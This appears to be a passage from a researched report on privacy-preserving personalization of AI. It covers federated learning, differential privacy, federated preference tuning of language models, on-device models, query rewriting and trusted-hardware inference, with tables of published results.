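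In a live test of an English model, with 3.5 million phones in each group, the privacy budget fell to about a third, from 0.641 to 0.215, while typing speed and corrections stayed about the same. Those figures are on a different scale from ε. A standard conversion gives an ε of at most about 8.3 before and 4.7 after, so privacy improved, but by less than a factor of three suggests.

Outsiders can now check the noise as well, because the training programs are public. With the old system, a determined user could inspect the software on the phone but not what the server did. But Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security weaknesses. So far they have used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, far smaller than the model behind an AI assistant.

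### Apple's simulations and noisy polls

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's own system. At first the system only tested and adjusted models on users' devices, and Apple added federated training later.

A more recent Apple project comes closer to learning personal preferences. When someone asks the voice assistant for music without naming an app, a model guesses which app they want. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) simulated federated training for this model with about 788,000 examples. With ordinary training, the model chose the right app 85.6% of the time. With federated training at ε = 2, it reached 85.2% when each round used 10,000 devices, but only 83.0% when each used 1,000.

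A loss of less than half a percentage point at ε = 2 is better than Gboard's result, although choosing among a few apps is also an easier task. The simulation treated each example as a separate device. It also used data that Apple already held, which is hard to avoid because measuring the accuracy lost by not collecting data requires some collected data. The 2018 Gboard comparison relied on shared sentences for the same reason.

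Apple doesn't train models on phones for some features of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. It explains in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* how it finds out what people ask for when they create custom emoji. It checks whether a certain phrase has appeared on people's phones, and each phone sometimes sends a random answer instead of the true one, much like the survey with the coin. Hundreds of people have to use a phrase before Apple can detect it.

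Emails are too long for this, so Apple generates invented ones, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends numerical summaries of them to phones. Each phone finds the summary closest to a few of its owner's recent emails and returns a noisy vote for it. Apple then uses the invented emails with the most votes to test and improve its models. Only people who have opted in to sharing analytics take part. Apple reports neither the ε nor any measured benefit to users, so its method is hard to compare with Gboard's.

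### Recommenders that leave ratings on the phone

Film and product recommendations depend much more on the individual than keyboard suggestions do. An early design for these, federated collaborative filtering, appeared in 2019. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) notes that it learns from implicit feedback, such as clicks, rather than ratings. Researchers have since compared many federated recommenders with centralized ones, and the results conflict.

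*Breaking the Aggregation Bottleneck in Federated Recommendation* (2025) describes FedEM, a recommender that gives each phone its own adjusted version of the item vectors. FedEM beat centralized recommenders on most of the four datasets tested. In contrast, *FastPFRec* (2026) reports that centralized models were generally ahead on every dataset, even before strict privacy protection was added. *Federated Semantic Residuals for Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) reports some results favoring each approach. The table compares one centralized recommender, BM3, with one federated recommender, PFedRec, by the share of a user's liked items that appeared among 50 recommendations.

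| Dataset | Centralized (BM3) | Federated (PFedRec) |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| Cards | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| ML (films) | 16.6% | 1.6% |

The two differ in more than where they keep the data, so privacy can't explain all of the gaps. BM3, for instance, also uses images and descriptions of the items. The same paper presents an addition that lets federated recommenders use this kind of information too. It improved all three federated recommenders the researchers tried and narrowed their gaps with the best centralized methods.

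The comparison between FedEM and centralized models, which FedEM won, has a similar weakness. The centralized models used one set of item vectors for everyone, while FedEM adjusted the vectors for each user. A provider with all the data could make the same adjustments, so the result shows that personalizing the item vectors helps, but not that keeping data on phones does.

There is clearer evidence that this kind of learning is harder when people have little data. FedEM and similar methods could beat centralized recommenders on two MovieLens datasets, where users had rated many films and each phone had enough to learn from, but they struggled to do so on a music dataset with less than 1% of the user-item table filled. A phone with three ratings has little to train on, and it can't search other people's histories for similar users. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*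 (2025) points out that MovieLens data is usually dense, so success there may not carry over to a shop where most customers have bought only a few things.

Another drawback is that each phone must transfer more data as the catalogue grows. If each film vector has 50 numbers of four bytes each, 10,000 films take 2 megabytes, which a phone can easily download and return. A million products would take 200 megabytes every round. Sending each phone only the vectors it needs would reduce this, but the phone's request would reveal which products its owner has looked at. *FastPFRec* updates many of the item vectors less often, and its tests suggest that this saves computation without losing accuracy.

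### What each layer guarantees

| Design | What the provider can read | What the finished model can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | Each phone's changes, which may give away its data | Anything it has memorized |
| With secure aggregation | Only the total, if the provider follows the protocol | Anything it has memorized |
| With noise added by the server | The total, and each phone's changes too unless there is secure aggregation | A limited amount about any one person, depending on ε |
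| Encrypted uploads to trusted hardware, with noise | Only the noisy result, if the hardware is secure | A limited amount about any one person, depending on ε |

Federated learning alone still protects some privacy. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million chats because it had stored them. Google's 2018 system kept each phone's changes to the model in memory only until it had added them up, so there would have been no archive of messages for a court to demand or an intruder to steal. But this depended on how Google ran the server. A provider could have kept the changes and recovered text from them.

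A system needs secure aggregation because the provider may otherwise be able to read Ruth's words while the model trains. It also needs noise, or other people may be able to extract those words from the finished model.

### Who decides what the model learns

None of these layers restricts what the model can be used for. Ruth's phone could help train a model that predicts who will soon pay for residential care. Nobody would read her messages, and the noise would hide her contribution. The provider could then run the finished model on her phone and show her advertisements for care homes. As with the study of smoking and cancer, this would not breach differential privacy.

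Google proposed replacing advertising cookies with FLoC, which used a variant of federated learning to group people by their browsing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that FLoC could make people easier to track, and Google later dropped it. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes from this case that federated learning protects privacy only if the application is meant to protect it too.

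Federated learning can even widen the range of data a company learns from. *Applied Federated Learning* (2022) presents a design from Meta that trains models on data from its servers together with data that exists only on users' devices. The data on those devices might then shape what people see, even if they would never have agreed to upload it.

Federated learning makes it harder to use people's data for a new purpose later. A provider can reuse data on its own server years afterwards without involving the user's phone. With federated training, it has to send the phone a new task, and under Google's new system it has to publish the program before the phone uploads anything. An outside expert could notice if a keyboard company started training a model on illness. But Google decides which programs go on the published list, and the list shows how a program trains a model, not what Google will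 do with the model. Users can opt out of contributing their own data, but that doesn't stop the provider from training or using the model.

Users could also have a say in the model's goal. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, ran a federated recommender with 8,807 titles for 53 days and let its 22 participants choose between recommendations that matched their tastes and more varied ones. Participants changed their settings 248 times. They clicked slightly more often when they had chosen the close match, but with so few people that difference means little. This kind of choice doesn't depend on federated learning, since a provider could offer it with centralized data or use federated learning without offering it.

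## Can language models learn individual preferences without pooling them?

A keyboard company can average what its users' phones learn, because most people who type "see you" want similar next words. Advice is harder to average, because a model halfway between a user who puts family first and one who puts career first may suit neither. In 2026 several research teams tested ways for a language model to learn from many people's choices and still adapt to each person, without collecting the choices on a server. The adaptation worked in small experiments, mostly with simulated users. None of these experiments added the noise that limits what a finished model can leak.

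### Learning from a chosen and a rejected answer

The older way to train a language model on preferences has two stages. The developer fits a reward model to people's choices, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the choices directly. Each example consists of a request, the answer the person chose and the answer they rejected. Training tries to reduce this loss:

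loss = −log σ(β · [(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)) − (log π₀(chosen) − log π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the current model would write an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ turns a score into a probability, as in PReF. The larger β is, the less the model has to move away from the original to satisfy the loss.

Suppose Ruth prefers an answer that suggests asking about remote work over one that tells her to accept the job. The original model gives these answers log probabilities of −40 and −38, respectively, so it is about seven times as likely to write the one she rejected. Before training, the two models are identical, so the difference in square brackets is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some training, the new model's log probabilities are −39 and −42. The difference is now 3 − (−2) = 5, and with β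 = 0.2 the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31.

An example's effect on the model is proportional to σ(−β × difference), which falls from 0.50 to 0.27 as the model learns Ruth's choice. A phone's update therefore mostly reflects the owner's choices that the model predicts poorly.

A DPO example contains the user's request as well as their choice, which is a single bit of information. If Ruth's examples come from her ordinary chats, they mention her father's dementia and the job offer, so a provider that pools DPO data gets much more than her preferences.

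### A shared model with a private adapter

Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, leave the examples on users' devices and give each user a private adapter. One round works like this:

1. The server sends the current shared model to the devices taking part.
2. Each device adds its owner's adapter, which it has kept from earlier rounds.
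3. The device trains both the shared model and the adapter on its owner's examples, for three DPO steps.
4. It returns the change to the shared model and keeps the adapter.
5. The server averages the changes and starts the next round.

The adapter is small because it consists of two thin tables of numbers whose product the device adds to a larger table of weights. For a 768-by-768 table, the adapter needs 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Jiang and Sarkar keep adapters private because averaging them would dilute what is individual about each user, and because an adapter trained on someone's choices can reveal those choices.

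They tested the method on a very small language model, with 82 million parameters, and five simulated users with 120 examples each. One dataset, SHP, contains pairs of Reddit comments, in which the comment with more votes counts as preferred. The other, HH-RLHF, contains crowdworkers' choices between two AI answers. The table shows how often each model favoured the preferred text.

| Method | SHP | HH-RLHF |
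|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled data | 75% | 80% |
| Plain federated DPO | 82% | 92% |
| Federated DPO with private adapters | 80% | 95% |

With private adapters, individual users' results ranged from about 75% to 85% on SHP and from 88% to 97% on HH-RLHF. Elsewhere the paper reports an HH-RLHF average of 90% to 92%, which would remove the adapters' apparent advantage.

The test could hardly have shown a benefit from personalization anyway, because Jiang and Sarkar assigned the examples to users at random, so the five users had no distinct tastes to learn. They also measured accuracy on the training examples, which rewards memorization. The low score for pooled data also means little, because that model learned from four examples per step, while the federated versions combined batches of four from five users. Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge all these limitations.

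The private adapter doesn't keep all of Ruth's information on her phone either. Her phone still uploads a change to the shared model, which is computed from her examples. Jiang and Sarkar warn that this change may leak more than an adapter would because it contains more numbers. At four bytes per weight, each device uploads about 330 megabytes per round, or 26 gigabytes over the experiment's 80 rounds, even though the model is far smaller than any current assistant.

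### When users want opposite things

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative experiment, in which users' preferences conflicted. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, they simulated 40 users in four equal groups. Each group preferred either simple or PhD-level explanations, and either humorous or serious ones. The researchers trained reward models in three ways, then had each user's device adapt the resulting model to that user's choices.

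| Starting model | Accuracy before adapting | Accuracy after 10 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled data | 50% | 52% |
| A separate pooled model for each group | 92% | 91% |
| One federated model | 50% | 93% |

The federated model was no better than chance at first, but after ten steps it did slightly better than models built for the user's own group. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people who like jokes and people who dislike them both need a model that can recognize a joke. Training on either kind of user strengthens that ability, while their opposite preferences cancel out in the average. For example, if half the phones move the weight on humour to +1 and half to −1, the average is 0, and a new user's phone only has to move it a short way in one direction.

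The cancellation fails when one group is larger. If three quarters of users push a weight to +1 and the rest push it to −1, the average is +0.5, which is further from the minority's value than from the majority's. In a version where 30 of the 40 users preferred simple explanations, accuracy was 62% after ten local steps. It rose to 92% when the server drew users evenly from the four groups. Plain averaging reached 91% when training ran for 400 rounds instead of 200, so the imbalance mainly slowed learning.

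A real provider wouldn't know the groups in advance, so Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, begins by training several models and assigning each user to the one that best fits their choices. It then trains a single model, sampling evenly from the resulting groups. This makes the shared model fairer to minorities, but it reveals each user's group to the server. How sensitive that information would be depends on whether the groups reflected something harmless, such as a taste for jokes, or followed religion or politics.

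They also used choices by 34 real annotators, who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows each model's accuracy after it had adapted to the individual annotator.

| Training before adaptation | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the annotator's own choices) | 54.6% | 61.1% | 67.7% |
| One model on pooled data | 61.0% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| Plain federated learning | 63.0% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
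| FedGD | 64.4% | 70.3% | 72.4% |

Other people's choices clearly helped, and the devices didn't have to share them in raw form. FedGD's lead over plain federated learning is too small to be sure of, since it comes from a single run with 50 test choices per annotator. Its lead over the pooled model is larger, but that is because of how the researchers trained the pooled model, not because they pooled the data. A provider with all the choices could run the federated procedure on its own servers and get the same result.

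### When each user has few examples

The 34 annotators made about 144,500 comparisons, an average of 4,250 each, while Ruth might make twenty. With so few examples, a device can easily treat a chance choice as a preference or fail to find any pattern.

In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe each user by 32 numbers, which a shared network estimates from that user's choices. When data is scarce, the network tends to give everyone nearly the same uninformative numbers. To counter this, each device uses other users' numbers as a guide to what plausible numbers look like, and learns which users to give more weight. An extra term in the loss also pushes users with conflicting preferences towards different numbers.

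Koo and colleagues split HH-RLHF among 10, 50 or 100 simulated users. Half had only examples about helpfulness, and the rest had only examples about avoiding harm. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the answers from the trained version of Gemma-2B.

| Simulated users | Method | More helpful | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
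| 10 | Plain federated DPO | 52% | 83% |
| 10 | Koo and colleagues' method | 73% | 96% |
| 100 | Plain federated DPO | 41% | 75% |
| 100 | Koo and colleagues' method | 60% | 92% |

The method also worked for people who hadn't taken part in training. In a test with 20 users, it scored 63% on helpfulness for newcomers and 65% for the original participants. The newcomers' devices only had to estimate the 32 numbers. But two opposite groups are much easier to tell apart than thousands of people with overlapping values, and the paper gives no comparison with pooled data.

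The privacy protection is weaker than the word "federated" suggests. Each device sends the server a summary of its owner's 32 numbers. The server passes these summaries to other users' devices and uses them to train the final language model. Ruth's messages stay on her phone, but the provider receives a compact profile of her preferences.

Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, address data scarcity by training starting models to adapt from a few examples. They give each simulated user a set of priorities, such as 63% helpfulness, 25% humour and 11% harmlessness. They group users whose priorities call for similar changes to the model, and each group trains its own starting model. Each device adapts that model using a few of its owner's examples, and the server then moves the starting model towards the adapted versions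 so that later users need fewer steps to adapt it.

Yang and colleagues trained on 131 simulated users with one dataset and 95 with another, then tested on new users who had 20 examples each. A reward model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with scores weighted by each user's priorities. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores on the first dataset were 0.72 without training, 0.76 with a starting model from plain federated averaging, and 0.83 with the new method. On the second dataset, the score was 0.74 with plain averaging and 0.79 with the new method. They don't compare the new method with a model trained on pooled choices.

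### One starting model or several?

Kim and colleagues conclude that one shared starting model is enough, while Yang and colleagues build one for each group. The choice affects privacy as well as accuracy, because the server must learn something about each user's preferences to form groups.

The best evidence for a single model comes from the real annotators. With the smallest language model, a rival method that kept a separate model for each group it discovered reached 57%, against 63% for plain federated learning. In the simulation, even models trained on the true groups had no advantage after local adaptation. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, but it is a dissertation and Kim is also first author of the other paper, so it is not independent support. It adds the condition that users' devices can do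 enough fine-tuning.

The users in Yang and colleagues' study could do very little. The study's main comparison favours groups, but the method with groups also includes the rehearsal stage, so some or all of the gain could come from rehearsing. The gain also shrinks when averaged over several stages of training, to 3.3 percentage points on the first dataset and 1.8 on the second. A separate test compares two ways of forming groups, so it doesn't show whether groups are necessary.

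Both findings may be right. Kim and colleagues' simulated users each had well over a thousand choices, enough to quickly adapt a neutral model to their preferences. With only twenty choices, it helps if the model starts closer to the user's preferences. The simulated groups also had exactly opposite tastes, which cancel out, whereas real people's values overlap. Given this uncertainty, a provider that cares about privacy has a good reason to try a single model with rehearsal first.

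| Study | Users | Compared with pooled data | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Sarkar | 5 simulated | Higher accuracy, but an unequal comparison | Changes to the whole shared model |
| Kim and colleagues | 40 simulated and 34 real | Higher accuracy | Changes to a shared adapter, and each user's group |
| Koo and colleagues | 10 to 100 simulated | Not compared | Changes to shared weights, and a summary of each user's preferences |
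| Yang and colleagues | 131 and 95 simulated | Not compared | Changes to a group's model, and information about each user's priorities |

Even for the 34 real people, researchers only simulated a federated system, dividing an existing dataset by annotator across simulated devices. None of the four studies used differential privacy in these experiments, so they have no ε to report and offer no formal privacy guarantee for either a whole user or a single example.

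### What noise costs a language model

*VaultGemma* (2025) provides the clearest measurement of that missing protection. It presents a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy, at ε = 2. The table compares this model with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
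|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |

Google's team puts the private model about five years behind ordinary ones. Part of that gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from noise. Performance dropped most on trivia, probably because few documents mention any one obscure fact, so noise hides it much as it hides the ratings of an obscure film. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines whether private training affects how often a model makes things up.

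In return, the model seems not to have memorized its training text. Google's team gave it the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued them correctly. They found no memorized passages, even allowing for small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized some.

But the guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, rather than a person. For someone who had written a hundred such sequences, the limits would add up to ε = 200, which is too high to provide meaningful protection. The training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately.

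To learn preferences privately, a developer can start with an ordinary model and add noise only while fine-tuning it on users' choices. This protects the choices, but not the people whose text was used to train the original model. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes the performance gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial, especially for large models, and proposes fine-tuning selectively to narrow it.

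Much of this work also protects only small units of data. For example, *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) guarantees privacy for each prompt, which does little for someone who has sent hundreds. Gboard shows that a guarantee can cover everything on a phone, but its models are tiny and it can learn from millions of phones.

The preference studies had far too few users for the noise to average out as it does in Gboard. A Gboard round averages the noise over thousands of phones, which reduces it to about a thousandth of the largest change a phone may contribute. With ten users per round, as in Koo and colleagues' larger tests, the same noise would be 0.7 times that change in every weight of the model, too much to learn any individual's preferences, or even a group's.

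Another option is to create artificial preference examples under differential privacy, as in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). A developer could then train any number of models on the artificial examples without further privacy loss, as long as it didn't use the real ones again.

### How far the recommender results carry over

Private recommenders add noise only to the shared part of the model, and this approach should carry over well to language models. A developer could add noise to the shared weights but not to Ruth's adapter. The adapter would still have to stay on her device, or at least be inaccessible to other people.

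Noise is a bigger problem for language models because the developer has to add it to every shared weight. The total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the limit on each user's contribution stays the same. In Jiang and Sarkar's example, sharing a 12,288-number adapter instead of the full table of 589,824 weights would cut the total noise by a factor of about seven. Their design instead shares the large table and keeps the small adapter private, so protecting it would require more noise. Sharing one adapter and adding a second, private one on top would require less.

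A language model has less to learn from its users than a recommender does. A recommender learns about an obscure film mainly from the few people who have rated it, but a language model has already learned from public text what a joke is, or a duty to a parent. It needs users' choices mainly to learn which of these things matter to people. Its knowledge from public text is similar to the public facts about actors and genres that improved private recommenders.

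These figures don't carry over to assistants. The private recommender that lost 6% of its recall at ε = 10 had tens of thousands of people choosing from the same catalogue. Users of an assistant rarely see the same two answers, and there is no withheld rating to check the advice against. The preference studies used GPT-4o or a reward model to judge answers, or counted how often a model picked the right answer from a pair. None of these methods can show whether Ruth would be glad, a year later, that she took the advice. A convincing test would need thousands of real users with a few dozen choices each, a privacy guarantee covering all of each person's data, and questions on which the users' values conflict.

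## Can an assistant use a personal profile that its provider cannot read?

Federated learning and added noise protect people's data during training. They don't help when Ruth asks a question, because the model then needs her own details, without errors. Other methods can keep the provider from reading those details. The model can run on Ruth's phone. Her phone can keep the profile and send a hosted model only a rewritten version of her request. Or a hosted model can run inside a trusted execution environment, which keeps the company that operates the server from reading the data inside.

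Suppose Ruth types, "Should I take the job? They want an answer by Friday." A good answer would use nearly all of the profile stored on her phone, which contains her 19 value scores, her father's diagnosis, a note that she visits him every evening, and her current salary.

| Where the model runs | What leaves Ruth's phone | What the provider can read |
|---|---|---|
| On her phone | Nothing | Nothing |
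| On the provider's servers, with a rewritten request | A general question about jobs and caring for a parent | That question, and the account it came from |
| On the provider's servers, in trusted hardware | Her request and the relevant parts of her profile, encrypted | Roughly when someone asked and how much they sent, if the system works as described |

### Running the model on the device

A phone can now run a useful language model offline. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* compares models that fit in 8 GB of memory after compression to 4 bits per weight or fewer. It averages scores from five tests covering tool use, instruction following, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. According to Rozier's *L'IA sur smartphone*, Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B led on 30 November 2026 with 69 out of 100. On an iPhone 18 Pro, it generated 80 tokens per second and finished a standard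 256-token reply in 3.8 seconds.

The high score probably depends on long written reasoning. When the testers cut off every answer after a minute, LFM3-1.7B fell to second place on the same phone, and the new leader scored only 52. Ruth has until Friday, so she could wait a few minutes for a better answer. But none of the five tests covers advice, and a model that is good at mathematics may still give poor advice about a father with dementia.

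Computers can run larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best score on a general index of AI ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The 2026 model fits only after heavy compression, which can make a model less accurate. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

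The gap is shorter for the best downloadable model of any size. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' release dates and their scores on an index. The best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on 3 December. The best downloadable model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

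Ruth couldn't run Kimi at home, though. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even at 4 bits each they take up 1.4 terabytes, as much memory as eleven of those MacBooks or more than a hundred phones. The model saves computation by using only about 104 billion parameters at a time, but the machine has to keep all of them in memory because the next word may need different ones. A hospital or a company could run Kimi on its own servers. If Ruth rented a server for it, she would have to trust the server's owner instead of the model's provider.

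Many requests don't need the best model. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested local models on a million single-turn queries and found that they successfully answered 88.7%, judged against leading hosted models. These queries had no earlier conversation behind them, so the result may not hold for requests that depend on a long personal history. Some parts of personalization also depend less on model size. In the IndieValueCatalog experiment, a small model trained on other people's survey answers predicted individuals' values much better than GPT-4o did. A phone could use a specialized model like that to work out what Ruth cares about, even if it needed help with the advice.

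Keeping everything on the phone doesn't protect the profile from someone who can unlock the phone. If the phone makes a readable backup on the provider's servers, the provider can read the profile too.

### Sending a rewritten request

Ruth's phone could get an opinion from a stronger, hosted model by sending it a question that doesn't mention her: "How should someone weigh a better-paid job in another city against living near a parent who needs care?" The hosted model would set out the main considerations, and a small model on the phone would apply them to her profile.

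Dash and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's memory entries, also built a tool for this kind of rewriting. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The tool uses open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which need a good computer and won't run on a phone. The researchers adapted the models by fine-tuning them on about 87 examples from five users or by putting ten examples in the prompt.

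They report that over 94% of the rewritten queries no longer tied sensitive information to the user. In the test behind this figure, GPT-4o compared about 36 queries with their rewritten versions and chose the one in each pair that attributed less to the user. It chose the rewritten version in 94.4% of cases for the fine-tuned model and in all cases for the prompted one.

That is a weak standard, because the more private of two versions can still reveal a lot. A rewrite that removed Ruth's name but kept her father's diagnosis and address would meet it. The rewritten question also still comes from her account. A provider that receives a question about quitting cannabis from a logged-in user can infer that the user probably uses cannabis.

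To test whether the rewritten queries were still useful, Dash and colleagues sent them to ChatGPT and compared the responses with the original ones. Software turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The responses to the rewritten queries were about as close to the original responses as those ChatGPT gave when it received the original queries without the earlier conversation. Two of the researchers also judged the results by hand and found that 87% to 91% of the rewritten queries were still useful, depending on the model.

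Responses with similar meanings can differ in quality. Two replies to Ruth could count as very similar because both discuss salary, housing and her father's care, even if one advises her to go and the other to stay. The measure would also penalize a rewritten query that got a better answer than the original. And since leaving out the earlier conversation barely changed ChatGPT's responses, these queries probably needed little personal context, whereas Ruth's question needs a lot.

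*PAPILLON* (2024) tested answer quality more directly. In its system, a local model reads the private request and writes a new prompt for a hosted model, then uses the hosted model's answer to reply to the original request. In tests on real chat requests that contained personal information, the best version maintained answer quality for 85.5% of requests, according to an AI judge, and passed 7.5% of the personal details to the hosted model.

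The split lowered quality for about one request in seven and still let some details through. The details in this test were ones that identify people, such as names, which a model can often leave out without changing the question. Ruth's case is harder because her father's illness is part of her question.

Her phone could instead ask for three versions of the advice, one for someone who puts family first, one for someone who puts career first and one for someone who mainly wants security, and show her only the one that fits her. The provider would learn that she is weighing a job against a parent's care, but not what she values most. This takes three times as much computation, and a follow-up question about one of the versions could reveal which one fits her.

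### Processing the request in trusted hardware

If the answer depends on details that Ruth can't leave out, her phone can send them to a server that the provider can't look into. Gboard's newest training system relies on the same kind of hardware, but here the program answers a request instead of training a model:

1. When the server starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
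2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. Ruth's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the request and the relevant parts of her profile so that only the protected program can decrypt them.
5. The model reads them and writes an answer in memory that the server's operator can't read.
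6. The program encrypts the answer for Ruth's phone and deletes her data.

The signature proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A program that forwarded every request to the company's marketing staff would also have a valid fingerprint. The log has to be public so that outside experts can examine the listed programs, though it only helps if someone does. The log's design shows if anyone removes or changes an entry, so the company can't secretly give Ruth's phone a special version.

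A server that deletes everything after each answer can't store Ruth's profile, so her phone has to store it and send the relevant parts with every request. The company also has no archive for a court to demand, unlike in the *New York Times* case, which involved chat logs. A court could order the company to change the program to keep future requests, but the changed program would have a new fingerprint, and Ruth's phone wouldn't send it anything unless that fingerprint was in the log.

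### Apple, Google and WhatsApp

Three large companies have built systems of this kind for consumers.

| System | What it does | Processors | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) | Handles requests too demanding for the device | Apple's own, in the original design | Apple publishes the software for inspection and pays for reports of flaws |
| Google's Private AI Compute (2025) | Runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones | Google's own AI chips | The security firm NCC Group reviewed it |
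| WhatsApp's Private Processing (2025) | Summarizes messages and suggests wording | AMD and Nvidia | NCC Group and another security firm, Trail of Bits, reviewed it |

Apple's security team explained its server design in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024). The servers keep no user data after answering a request, and engineers cannot log in remotely to look inside them while they run. A relay operated by another company hides the user's internet address from Apple, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer Ruth's requests to a server he has broken into. Researchers can run the published software on a Mac and earn up to $1 million for finding a serious flaw.

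That design relied on Apple making both the phone and the server's processor, and it no longer covers everything Apple offers. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini and on Nvidia chips. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says the data is never stored. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that some of Apple's AI features now use Google's servers and that Apple has added a popup about this. People who use those features depend on more companies than the 2024 design required.

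NCC Group found several weaknesses in Google's system. For example, under certain conditions, an observer might use timing to link a request to a user. Google considered this a low risk and said it was working on fixes for other problems. Overall, NCC Group judged that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as a whole decided to expose it. That exception matters because such a system is meant to remove the need to trust the provider.

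A failure in WhatsApp's system would do more harm because it would expose end-to-end encrypted messages that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, couldn't read before. The messages also belong partly to other people. If Ruth's brother writes to her about their father, he may not want an AI model to summarize his message. WhatsApp makes the feature optional and has a setting that lets people in a chat stop each other from using it on their messages.

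Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch. Among other problems, it found that the server read some of its settings after the processor had computed the fingerprint. An insider might have changed what the program did without changing its fingerprint. Meta fixed the serious problems, but the case shows why publishing a fingerprint isn't enough. It took specialists with access to the system to notice that the fingerprint left out those settings.

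### Hardware weaknesses and speed

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted hardware. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as how long it takes. Others require physical access to the server. In 2025, academic teams showed that physical attacks using inexpensive equipment could defeat the protections in current products from several major chip makers. An attacker who extracts the right keys may also be able to fake the proof that a server is running approved software.

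Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. Guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the servers, but not the operator. Trusted hardware therefore protects Ruth well against a curious employee or a network intruder, but less well against a provider determined to attack its own machines. Hiding who sent each request limits the damage, because someone who breaks into one server gets only the requests that happen to reach it.

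The protection slows replies only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared language models on the same Nvidia chips with the protection switched on and off. For most typical requests, the loss of speed was below 7%, so a ten-second reply would take less than 10.8 seconds. The largest models and longest texts had almost no loss. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip, and a large model spends far more time calculating than moving data. The measurements don't include the time a phone needs to check the server or send its request through a relay.

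### Computing on encrypted data

A server with trusted hardware still decrypts Ruth's data inside the chip. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting the server calculate with her data while it stays encrypted and return an encrypted result that only her phone can open. Her privacy then wouldn't depend on the server's hardware or its owner's honesty.

Computing on encrypted data is slow. The server can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but a language model also needs other operations, such as exponentials, which the server has to approximate with long series of additions and multiplications. Each encrypted number also contains a small random error that helps hide the data. Every multiplication makes this error larger, so the server has to repeatedly reduce it before it ruins the result, and each reduction is slow. Encrypted numbers also take up far more memory than ordinary ones.

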